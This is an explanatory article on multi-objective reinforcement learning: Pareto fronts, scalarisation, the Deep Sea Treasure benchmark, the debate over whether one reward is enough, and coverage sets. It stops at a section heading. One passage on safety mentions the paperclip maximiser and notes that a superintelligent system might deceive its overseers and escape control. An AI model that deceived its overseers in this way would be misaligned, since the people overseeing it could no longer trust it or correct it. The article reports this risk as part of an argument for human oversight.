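# Multi-objective reinforcement learning: algorithms, Pareto fronts and the choice of a safe policy

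## Vector rewards, trade-offs and the Pareto front

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) replaces that number with a list of numbers, one for each objective, meaning a quantity the agent should do well on.

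Many practical problems have this form. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam. Farmers downstream need water in the growing season, so the operator stores it through winter and spring, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood its shores. Until someone decides how much flood risk a given amount of irrigation is worth, there are many reasonable ways to run the dam but no single best one. Much of the field is about finding these reasonable ways and choosing among them.

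### One reward: the Markov decision process

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem down as a Markov decision process. Take a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. In the notation of Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, the process has these parts:

- $S$, the set of states: where the robot is, what it carries, who is in the corridor.
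- $A$, the set of actions: drive on, turn, slow down, wait.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the transition function: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a,s')$, the reward function: the expected reward for that step.
- $\mu$, the probabilities of the different starting states.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1.

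The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy picks actions at random with set probabilities. The value of a policy is the discounted total of rewards that it earns on average:

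$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]$$

Here $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that follows the agent's action at step $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible random outcomes. For tasks that end after a limited number of steps, researchers often add up the rewards without discounting.

One can also ask for the value of a single state, meaning the total the agent can expect from there onwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

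$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Most learning methods use the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

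The classic way to learn these numbers is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates, and after each step it moves one entry a little way towards what it has just observed:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves a table entry toward the new estimate. Suppose the entry for "drive on" is 5, the robot drives on and receives a reward of 1, and the best entry in the new state is 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry rises from 5 to 5.32. The entries converge to the true optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

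All of this depends on rewards adding up over time. Because the total is a sum, the reward the robot has already earned adds the same amount to each of its options and cannot change which one is best. The robot can therefore ignore its past and plan from the present state alone. This is why a single-objective problem of this kind always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Roijers and colleagues stress that the Bellman equation relies explicitly on additive returns, and that some multi-objective problems break this assumption.

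### Several rewards: the value vector

A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one part of the definition. The reward function now returns a vector $\mathbf{r}$, a list of $d$ numbers with $d$ at least 2, and the value of a policy becomes a vector of the same length:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \left(V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_d^{\pi}\right), \qquad V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,1} + \gamma\, r_{i,2} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,3} + \cdots \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]$$

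Here $r_{i,1}$ is the first reward on objective $i$, $r_{i,2}$ the second, and so on. Each entry of this value vector is an ordinary value, the expected total reward for one objective. For any fixed policy, the Bellman equation still holds for each entry, so evaluating the policy on each objective is no harder in principle than before. The difficulty is the "max" in Q-learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) describes a multi-objective version in which the table holds a list of Q-values for every state and action, and it is no longer obvious which of two lists is larger.

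For example, suppose the delivery robot has two objectives, a task reward for parcels delivered and a safety reward for keeping clear of people, and can follow only three deterministic policies. The numbers are invented, and their scale has no meaning beyond this example.

| Policy | What the robot does | Task | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the shortest route at full speed, people or no people | 10 | 0 |
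| B | Slows down near people and makes detours | 4 | 4 |
| C | Stays in its charging bay | 0 | 10 |

With one objective, either one policy scores higher than the other or the two tie. Here, A scores 6 higher than B on the task but 4 lower on safety, and the problem has no rule for deciding whether 6 units of task are worth 4 units of safety. Van Moffaert and Nowé call two such policies incomparable. B and C are also incomparable, as are A and C. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

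### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no judgement about what matters more. Add a clumsy fourth policy D, worth (3, 4), which makes the same detours as B but sometimes takes a parcel to the wrong floor. B equals D on safety and beats it on the task, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to pick D. This relation is Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

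$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \ \text{ and } \ \exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}$$

Discarding D is safe as long as more of one objective, with no loss on the others, is always an improvement. This assumption is very weak, and Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a sensible preference that violates it.

The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other available policy dominates. The term also refers to the value vectors of those policies. A, B and C are on the front, but D is not. If two policies have identical value vectors, neither dominates the other and both can be on the front. In practice one of them is enough, and a set that keeps at least one policy for each point of the front is called a Pareto coverage set.

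A policy can be on the Pareto front and still do very badly on one objective. Policy C never delivers a parcel, but it is on the front because no other policy matches its safety score. Policy A is also on the front, despite a safety score of zero. The front excludes a policy only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one, so we still have to choose among the policies that remain.

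It also depends on which policies are available. If an engineer found a policy worth (5, 5), it would dominate B, and B would no longer be on the front. A training run can therefore produce a wrong front if its search misses good policies. A, B and C form the front among deterministic policies, but the front can change if the robot is allowed to choose between policies at random.

### Turning the vector into one number

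To rank the policies on the front, someone has to decide how the objectives trade off. A scalarisation function expresses that decision by turning a value vector into a single number, and different reasonable functions can favour different policies. The most common choice is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.7 on the task and 0.3 on safety, A scores 7, B scores 4 and C scores 3. With the weights swapped, C comes first with 7 and A last with 3. A more cautious owner might judge each policy by the worse of its two scores, in which case B wins with 4 because A and C each score zero.

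Hayes and colleagues define a utility function as one that gives the value a user places on each vector of outcomes. A user can apply a utility function without being able to write it down, as a committee might when it compares the robot's three policies and votes for B.

Designers often scalarise at the start, collapsing the reward vector into one number and solving an ordinary Markov decision process. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a paper on how to select among MORL policies, says designers usually do this because finding a whole set of solutions takes a lot of computation. With a weighted sum, weighting the totals gives the same result as weighting each step's rewards and then adding, so the scalarised rewards still add up over time and Q-learning works unchanged.

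Other functions do not have this property. Suppose the robot earns (0, 3) on its first step and (3, 0) on its second, without discounting. The totals are (3, 3), and the smaller of them is 3. If a programmer instead takes the smaller value at each step, both steps score 0 and the sum is 0. When the function is applied to the totals, the value of the second step depends on what the robot earned on the first, and the Bellman equation does not account for that.

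### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure is the best-known small problem for testing multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithms against known answers. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) describes it as one of the field's first environments and a widely used benchmark ever since. In November 2026, *SURFACE* (2026), a paper on matching the solutions along a front to a given distribution of preferences, still included it among its tests.

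The agent steers a submarine over a grid 10 cells wide and 11 deep, starting in the top left corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and the environment is deterministic. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more valuable ones are further away. The time reward is −1 for every step. The treasure reward is 0 until the submarine reaches a treasure, which gives a reward equal to its value and ends the episode. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) counts 60 reachable cells, so a complete Q-table needs only about 240 entries per objective.

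The Pareto front is easy to work out by hand. A route that bumps into the sea floor takes an extra step to reach the same treasure, so the same route without the bump dominates it. The front therefore has ten points, one for the shortest route to each treasure.

The shape of the front depends on the values of the treasures. Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list two sets in common use:

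| Treasure | Value, original version | Value, convex version |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (nearest) | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2nd | 2 | 8.2 |
| 3rd | 3 | 11.5 |
| 4th | 5 | 14.0 |
| 5th | 8 | 15.1 |
| 6th | 16 | 16.1 |
| 7th | 24 | 19.6 |
| 8th | 50 | 20.3 |
| 9th | 74 | 22.4 |
| 10th (farthest) | 124 | 23.7 |

In the original version, the nearest treasure is one step away and worth 1, and the farthest is 19 steps away and worth 124. On a chart of treasure against time, a straight line between those two points reaches about 90 at 14 steps, but the treasure there is worth only 50. The other treasures in between also fall below the line, so the front curves inwards and is called concave. With the second set of values, the treasure at 14 steps is worth 20.3, above the line's value of about 17.3, and the front curves outwards and is convex. The robot's front is concave like the first, because the line from A to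 C passes through (5, 5) and B, at (4, 4), lies below it.

The difference matters a great deal for weighted sums. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the original problem has only two policies in its convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible weighted sum. Readers of results on Deep Sea Treasure therefore need to know which version the experimenters ran. MO-Gymnasium, a software library that many researchers now use for test problems, loads the convex map by default and offers the concave one as an option, according to its *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page.

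Success on either version is weak evidence about harder problems. Cassimon and colleagues call the original quite basic and not always representative of practical problems. They propose a replacement in which the submarine has momentum and fuel use is a third objective, and they calculate that it has at most 355,740 combinations of state and action. The original does make exploration difficult, because the near treasures are easy to find and end the episode at once, so an agent that explores too little may never learn that the distant ones exist.

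### The order of decisions

Hayes and colleagues recommend that a practitioner first collect whatever is known about the user's utility function and decide which kinds of policy are acceptable. A patient, for instance, would probably object to a treatment plan that picks medicines at random. These considerations determine whether the user needs one policy or a set of policies, and which set. Only then should the practitioner choose an algorithm that can find that policy or set. If the result is a set, someone must also design a way for the user to pick one policy from it.

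## Deciding whether one reward number is enough

Before looking for a set of policies, a practitioner has to decide whether to keep the objectives separate or combine them into one reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single reward, and some prominent researchers think that is enough for any goal.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total, over time, of one number the agent receives. This reward hypothesis is the best-known form of the view that one reward number is enough.

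The hypothesis is compatible with problems that have several objectives. Roijers and colleagues take it to imply that anyone can convert such a problem into an ordinary one in two steps. The designer chooses a scalarisation function, then finds a single reward whose expected total under each policy equals that policy's scalarised value. Either step can fail, because people may be unable to settle on a function, and for some functions no suitable reward exists.

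### "Reward is enough" and the reply

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim in *Reward is enough* that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. They distinguish this claim from Sutton's hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can describe.

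"Reward Is Enough" also gives the example of an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. The paper concludes that the exact choice of reward may matter little to whether intelligence emerges. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned sophisticated play in Go and chess from a reward for winning. The paper presents the broader idea as a conjecture and gives no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn.

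"Reward is enough" says little about multiple objectives. It argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk aversion, and that multi-objective learning is a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, a vector of length one. They grant that one reward may be enough for learning, knowledge and imitation. But a weighted sum can miss good compromises, and no single number can represent certain preferences, such as a strict order of priority over continuous outcomes. An agent that receives only one number also learns nothing about the separate quantities behind it, so it has little knowledge to reuse when its goal changes.

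Critics of scalar reward also argue from biology. An animal can go hungry for days but must respond to pain at once, so they doubt that one signal could cover both. This argument is weaker. Even Hamidi and Deacon (2025), who criticise scalar reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that a fixed function can combine many drives into one number, with the animal's current state accounting for shifts in each drive's importance. Hamidi and Deacon think the real difficulty is that many drives have lethal limits, and so act as minimum requirements instead of quantities to maximise.

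Vamplew and colleagues begin their safety argument with the pebble collector, which they compare to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They consider unrestricted maximisation of one reward inherently dangerous, and expect designers to make fewer mistakes when specifying each objective separately. They propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies and follows one, and an overseer reviews the result. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer switches policy. If the system misjudged the consequences, it trains further, and if an objective was missing, engineers add it.

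This is an argument about what people should build. It does not refute Silver and colleagues, since a pebble collector could be both highly intelligent and disastrous. Having several objectives also does not protect people by itself. If a designer adds pebbles and human safety together with fixed weights, the agent is again maximising one number, and that number still leaves out any harm the designer forgot. The stronger part of the argument is that people can inspect separate objectives and change the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, and that their approach would not guarantee control over it.

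### What a single reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what the hypothesis requires, without accepting or rejecting it. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step, but the discount factor may vary from step to step.

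Under these assumptions, they prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries X and Y, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers X to Y still does so after mixing both with the same Z in the same proportions.
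- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$, whatever the histories are.

The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility function $u$ whose average ranks all lotteries. The fifth allows us to split that utility into rewards for single steps:

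$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$.

The delivery robot's cautious owner judges a policy by the worse of its two average scores. These preferences violate independence, so no Markov reward can match them. The owner prefers B to A. But suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot follows the chosen policy or stays in its bay, as in C. Half A and half C averages (5, 5), while half B and half C averages (2, 7), so the owner now prefers the option with A.

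An owner who judges each day separately and averages afterwards satisfies independence but violates the fifth axiom, because the value of a step depends on the rewards the robot has already received that day, as with the rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0) earlier. One number can still work here if the reward function takes past events into account and gives each step a reward equal to the amount by which it raises the day's utility. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough for such a reward, although computing it may require a complete record of the past. Silver and colleagues define the environment broadly enough to allow such rewards, so their remark about risk is defensible, but it doesn't mean that an ordinary Markov reward is enough.

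In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward can represent a multi-objective task. They require the single-reward problem to keep the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and its reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original objective. They prove that a single reward can meet these conditions only if a weighted sum of the objectives can. Except in trivial cases, no single reward can therefore represent strict priorities or the worst-score rule under these conditions.

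Requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly is stricter than requiring it to make one chosen policy the best. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best. For policy B, the reward could be 1 whenever the robot does what B would do and 0 otherwise, but the designer must already know B to write it. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

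Some people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this risk aversion with a concave utility function, such as a logarithm, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a discounted total equal to such a function of the original total. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5 and covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the actual environment. In some environments a suitable reward does exist, but the designer needs detailed knowledge to construct it, and it may fail elsewhere.

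The remaining kind of task, called modal, depends on what could happen, as in "always be able to get back to the charging bay". For any one known environment, some reward expresses this instruction, but no single reward expresses it in all environments. Using separate objectives does not obviously help, because each entry of a reward vector is an ordinary reward.

An earlier workshop paper by Skalse and Abate, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, drew a blunter conclusion from the same three kinds of task. Wanting the worse of two averages to be as high as possible seems a reasonable goal, so it is hard to defend the hypothesis by arguing that preferences which violate the axioms are irrational and do not count as goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that Markov rewards have appealed more because they suit efficient algorithms than because of what they can express.

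### Three situations that call for separate objectives

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which the conversion to one reward is impossible, impractical or unwise.

**The weights are unknown during training.** Suppose a public transport system has to limit both travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and the operator pays for pollution with credits bought on an open market. Both objectives can then be measured in money, but the price of credits changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes a best one for every possible price, then use each day's price to choose among them.

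**The users can choose only when they see real alternatives.** A new train line would make public transport faster but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but a city council may find that figure unnatural or disagree about it. People often find it much easier to choose between actual plans than to state weights for hypothetical trade-offs. The algorithm can discard plans that no weights would favour and let the council choose among the rest.

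**The preferences are known but non-linear.** Suppose a building manager scores the delivery robot by the number of parcels received by whichever of two floors has received fewer. Everyone agrees on the formula, but the best floor to serve next depends on the deliveries so far. An engineer could add the delivery counts to the state, but the number of states grows very quickly with many floors and long episodes. A method designed for several objectives may be easier to use, even though the manager needs only one policy.

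### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers often skip this question and tune a single reward by trial and error. They assign rewards and penalties to events, train the agent, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process. The designer sees only the policies that a few guesses produce and may miss a much better one. The effect of an adjustment is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for electricity from a dam does not necessarily double its output.

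Training with a single reward can produce a worse policy than necessary. One example is the control of a wet clutch, a part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. One research team trained a controller with a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

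Tuning also gives engineers decisions that belong to someone else. An engineer who sets the penalty for a flood decides how much flood risk the people on the shore must accept. If those people or their government later change their minds, the engineers have to retrain the agent.

A single reward number also makes it hard to explain a decision afterwards. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. With one reward, the only answer might be that the value of swerving was 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner could then judge whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight.

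Learning the reward from human judgements does not remove this problem. A person who prefers one video of the robot to another may be responding to its speed or its caution. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning separate rewards from such comparisons, warns that a single learned reward can conflate different criteria.

### When a single reward is the better choice

A single reward is the better choice when the objectives have a fixed exchange rate that everyone concerned accepts. Roijers and colleagues cite a financial trading agent, whose reward can be the money it gains or loses. The transport system would also qualify if pollution credits had a fixed price and everyone agreed on the cost of lost time. The rate must also stay the same regardless of how much of each objective the agent has already earned, because otherwise the preferences are non-linear.

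Using separate objectives has drawbacks beyond the extra computation. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most research covers two to four. A team that trains on a single reward can still record each component separately, which takes little effort and makes the agent's behaviour easier to explain.

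### Several utility functions for one objective

Even when a problem has only one reward, people can disagree about what the user values. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the reward separate from the utility function in such problems too, and training policies for a range of possible utility functions.

Their example is a mining company that can work as usual or send most of its staff to explore a risky new site. The reward is the amount mined. The company has contracts to deliver a minimum amount, and breaking them would damage its reputation by some unknown sum $h$. Its utility is

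$$u_h = d \sum_i r_i - c\,(p + h)$$

where $d$ is the value of each unit mined, $p$ is the contractual penalty, and $c$ is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each unit is worth 1, the contracts require 80 units and the penalty is 20. Normal work yields 100 units for certain, while exploration yields 300 or nothing with equal probability. Normal work has a utility of 100 and exploration has an expected utility of $140 - h/2$, so exploration is better if $h$ is below 80. The managers can look at both policies and decide whether $h$ is above or below 80 without naming an exact figure.

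The same approach can produce policies for different discount factors, attitudes to risk or target amounts. With a target amount, utility falls once the agent has collected enough, so the agent has no incentive to keep gathering.

However, with a non-linear utility function, the agent may need a record of its past rewards as part of the state. The small extra rewards that engineers often add to speed up learning can then also change which policy is best. The proposal includes formulas and examples but no experiments.

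## Which set of policies to look for: what the surveys established

An algorithm that keeps the objectives separate can return one policy or many. Some users need the whole Pareto front, which many papers assume is the goal, but for others a much smaller set is enough. Surveys have since established when each applies. In some cases, the front leaves out the policy the user wants.

### What each survey covers

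Roijers and colleagues survey both planning, in which the algorithm knows the transition function, and learning, in which the agent has to discover it by acting. They found that authors had been solving different problems without saying so. They sorted these problems by whether the user needs one policy or several, whether the utility function is a weighted sum or we know only that it increases with each objective, and whether the policy may act at random. In their 2024 review, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon still call this the most commonly used taxonomy.

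*Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and Hu, 2015) describes the basic architecture of such systems, reviews representative algorithms and compares the field with related areas such as hierarchical and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Roijers and colleagues cite it as an example of work that starts from the Pareto front.

Hayes and colleagues' guide for practitioners keeps the taxonomy almost unchanged but adds three situations that call for separate objectives: the agent can question the user while it learns, the user's preferences can change over time, or the user can review a chosen policy and have the engineers revise the problem. In one example, a traffic-control agent treats pollution as a single objective until someone sees on a map that levels are high around a school. The engineers then split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive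 places such as schools.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) criticize these earlier surveys for concentrating on solution concepts and theory without studying recent algorithms comprehensively. They survey decomposition methods, which split a problem with several objectives into many single-objective problems, for instance one for each of several weightings of the objectives. They classify algorithms by design choices such as how to pick the weights and whether the policies share what they learn. Their survey is the better guide to building a set of policies once the reader has learned from the two older ones which set to build.

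The 2025 surveys are narrower. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) treats reinforcement learning as one application among several and concentrates on choosing preference vectors and learning the whole Pareto set. Two others cover only large language models. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) sorts the techniques into four groups, including multi-objective reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025) separates methods that train one policy from methods that train many.

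### Should the Pareto front be the goal?

In what Roijers and colleagues call the axiomatic approach, researchers assume that the answer to a multi-objective problem is its Pareto front. This approach is attractive because they don't have to ask the user anything. But the front is often very large and takes a lot of computation to find. Hayes and colleagues add that an algorithm may spend a lot of time approximating parts of the front that the user would never choose.

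The alternative is the utility-based approach, which Roijers and colleagues defend. They assume that the agent will eventually follow one policy, and that whoever picks it applies a utility function, if only implicitly. A set of policies therefore solves the problem if it contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) made the same case at a workshop, arguing that researchers should derive the target set from what they know about the user.

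Both approaches lead to the Pareto front when we know only that more of each objective is better and the user insists on deterministic policies, but the utility-based approach also gives a reason for choosing it. When we know more, the two approaches lead to different sets of policies. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods for sale on an open market, the utility function is a weighted sum with prices as weights, and much of the front may be useless.

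*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) points out two assumptions of the utility-based approach that can fail. One is that a utility function can express any preference, which is false for a strict order of priority over continuous outcomes. The other is that every utility function has a policy that maximises it.

The delivery robot shows how the second assumption can fail. Suppose the robot chooses at random each morning between policy A, worth (10, 0), and policy C, worth (0, 10). Its owner wants the highest average task reward that keeps average safety above 5, and assigns zero utility to any policy that misses this threshold. Following A on 49% of days gives an average task reward of 4.9, and 49.9% gives 4.99. Moving closer to 50% always increases the reward, but at exactly 50% average safety falls to 5 and the utility drops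 to zero, so no policy is best. In this case the owner could easily fix the problem by asking for "at least 5" instead of "above 5". Rodriguez-Soto also keeps utility functions, and proves conditions under which a utility function has the same best policies as the user's preferences.

### Two coverage sets

Roijers and colleagues call a policy undominated if it is best for at least one utility function in a given class. The user may not need all the undominated policies, because several may tie for best for the same utility function. A coverage set is a subset of them that contains a best policy for every utility function in the class.

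If the class consists of all weighted sums, the undominated policies form the convex hull, and the coverage set is a convex coverage set (CCS). Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the user allows, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be a list of positive weights that add up to 1. A subset of the convex hull is a CCS if

$$\forall \mathbf{w}\ \ \exists \pi \in \mathrm{CCS}\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\quad \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

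In words, whatever the weights, some policy in the set scores at least as well as every allowed policy.

If we know only that utility never falls when an objective improves, we need a Pareto coverage set (PCS). This is a subset of the Pareto front for which

$$\forall \pi' \in \Pi\ \ \exists \pi \in \mathrm{PCS}:\quad \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\ \text{ or }\ \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

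For the robot's three deterministic policies, the PCS is {A, B, C} and the CCS is {A, C}. With weight $w$ on the task and $1-w$ on safety, A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$ and B always scores 4. The better of A and C always scores at least 5, so B is not optimal for any weights.

When the user allows random choice, a CCS can be far smaller than the convex hull. With equal weights, A, C and every lottery between them score 5, so the hull contains infinitely many policies, but A and C alone form a CCS. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a finite CCS.

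A PCS can be too large to compute or to show anyone. One remedy is to accept a small loss $\epsilon$. The algorithm then needs to keep only enough policies that, for every allowed policy, there is a kept one that is no more than $\epsilon$ worse on any objective. A robot owner who would accept a loss of 4 units could drop B, because A is better on the task and exactly 4 units worse on safety.

### The taxonomy, cell by cell

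The table gives the answers that Roijers and colleagues derive for each kind of problem. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A non-stationary policy may also depend on the time or on what has happened so far.

| Utility function | Policies needed | May the policy act at random? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy |
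| Weighted sum | Several | Makes no difference | A CCS of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | One | No | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary |
| Any increasing function | One | Yes | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | Several | No | A PCS of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
| Any increasing function | Several | Yes | A CCS of deterministic stationary policies, to be mixed as needed |

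When the objectives are combined in a weighted sum with known weights, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Such a process always has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, so neither randomness nor memory can improve the result.

If the weights are unknown, the same argument applies to each possible choice of weights. The transport operator who faces a new price for pollution credits every day needs one deterministic stationary policy for each range of prices, and together these policies form a CCS.

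A non-linear utility function can require a non-stationary policy. Deschamps and colleagues give an example much like the robot that serves two floors. An autonomous truck delivers goods to two large clients, and its utility is the smaller of the two delivery totals. The truck can serve whichever client has received less so far, without any randomness, so the single policy the company needs is deterministic but non-stationary.

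If the user allows random choice, the best option may be a single policy that picks at random between fixed alternatives. The robot's cautious owner, for instance, would choose a policy that picks A or C with equal probability.

The remaining two kinds of problem arise when the utility function is both non-linear and unknown. A CCS is then enough if the user permits randomness, but otherwise a full PCS is needed. Some users have good reasons to refuse randomness. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam policy that has some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir. The nearby town could not accept such a policy, however good its other outcomes.

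### White's example: why memory can help

Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. An agent acts forever in a world with a single state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A deterministic stationary policy must take the same action every time, so there are only three such policies, and none dominates another.

Now let the agent alternate between the first two actions, starting with the first. It collects 3 units of the first objective at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and 3 units of the second at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The discounted totals are

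$$\mathbf{V} = \left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 30 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 30 |
| Always the third action | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between the first and second | 15.8 | 14.2 |

Alternating dominates the third action if the discount factor is above 0.5. Two steps of alternating bring rewards of (3, 3), while two steps of the third action bring (2, 2), but alternating makes the second objective wait one step for its first reward. With a discount factor of 0.4, alternating gives about (3.6, 1.4) and the third action about (1.7, 1.7), so neither dominates.

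The alternating policy is deterministic, but it has to remember which action it took last. If we allow such policies, the number of points on the front can grow without limit, because there are infinitely many patterns of actions. For example, taking the first action twice for every use of the second gives about (21.0, 9.0). The agent also cannot find such a policy by looking up the best action for its current state, because the right action in that state keeps changing. In tasks of fixed length, an algorithm can store separate values for each time step, but it cannot do so when the task never ends. d'Almeida and Mosse (2026) report in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* that existing table-based methods for finding several policies still work only for tasks that end.

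With a non-linear utility, an agent can come to prefer a different action partway through a task. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the first step always earns (1, 0) and the second offers a choice between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The user wants a total close to (3.5, 20) and judges a result by its larger miss, with misses on the second objective divided by 19. Counting both steps, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with larger misses of 0.5 and 1, so (2, 20) is the better choice. Counting only the second step, the larger misses are 1.5 and 1, so (3, 1) looks better. An agent that replans at each state and ignores what it has already earned would therefore abandon its original plan.

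### Why mixture policies fill in the front

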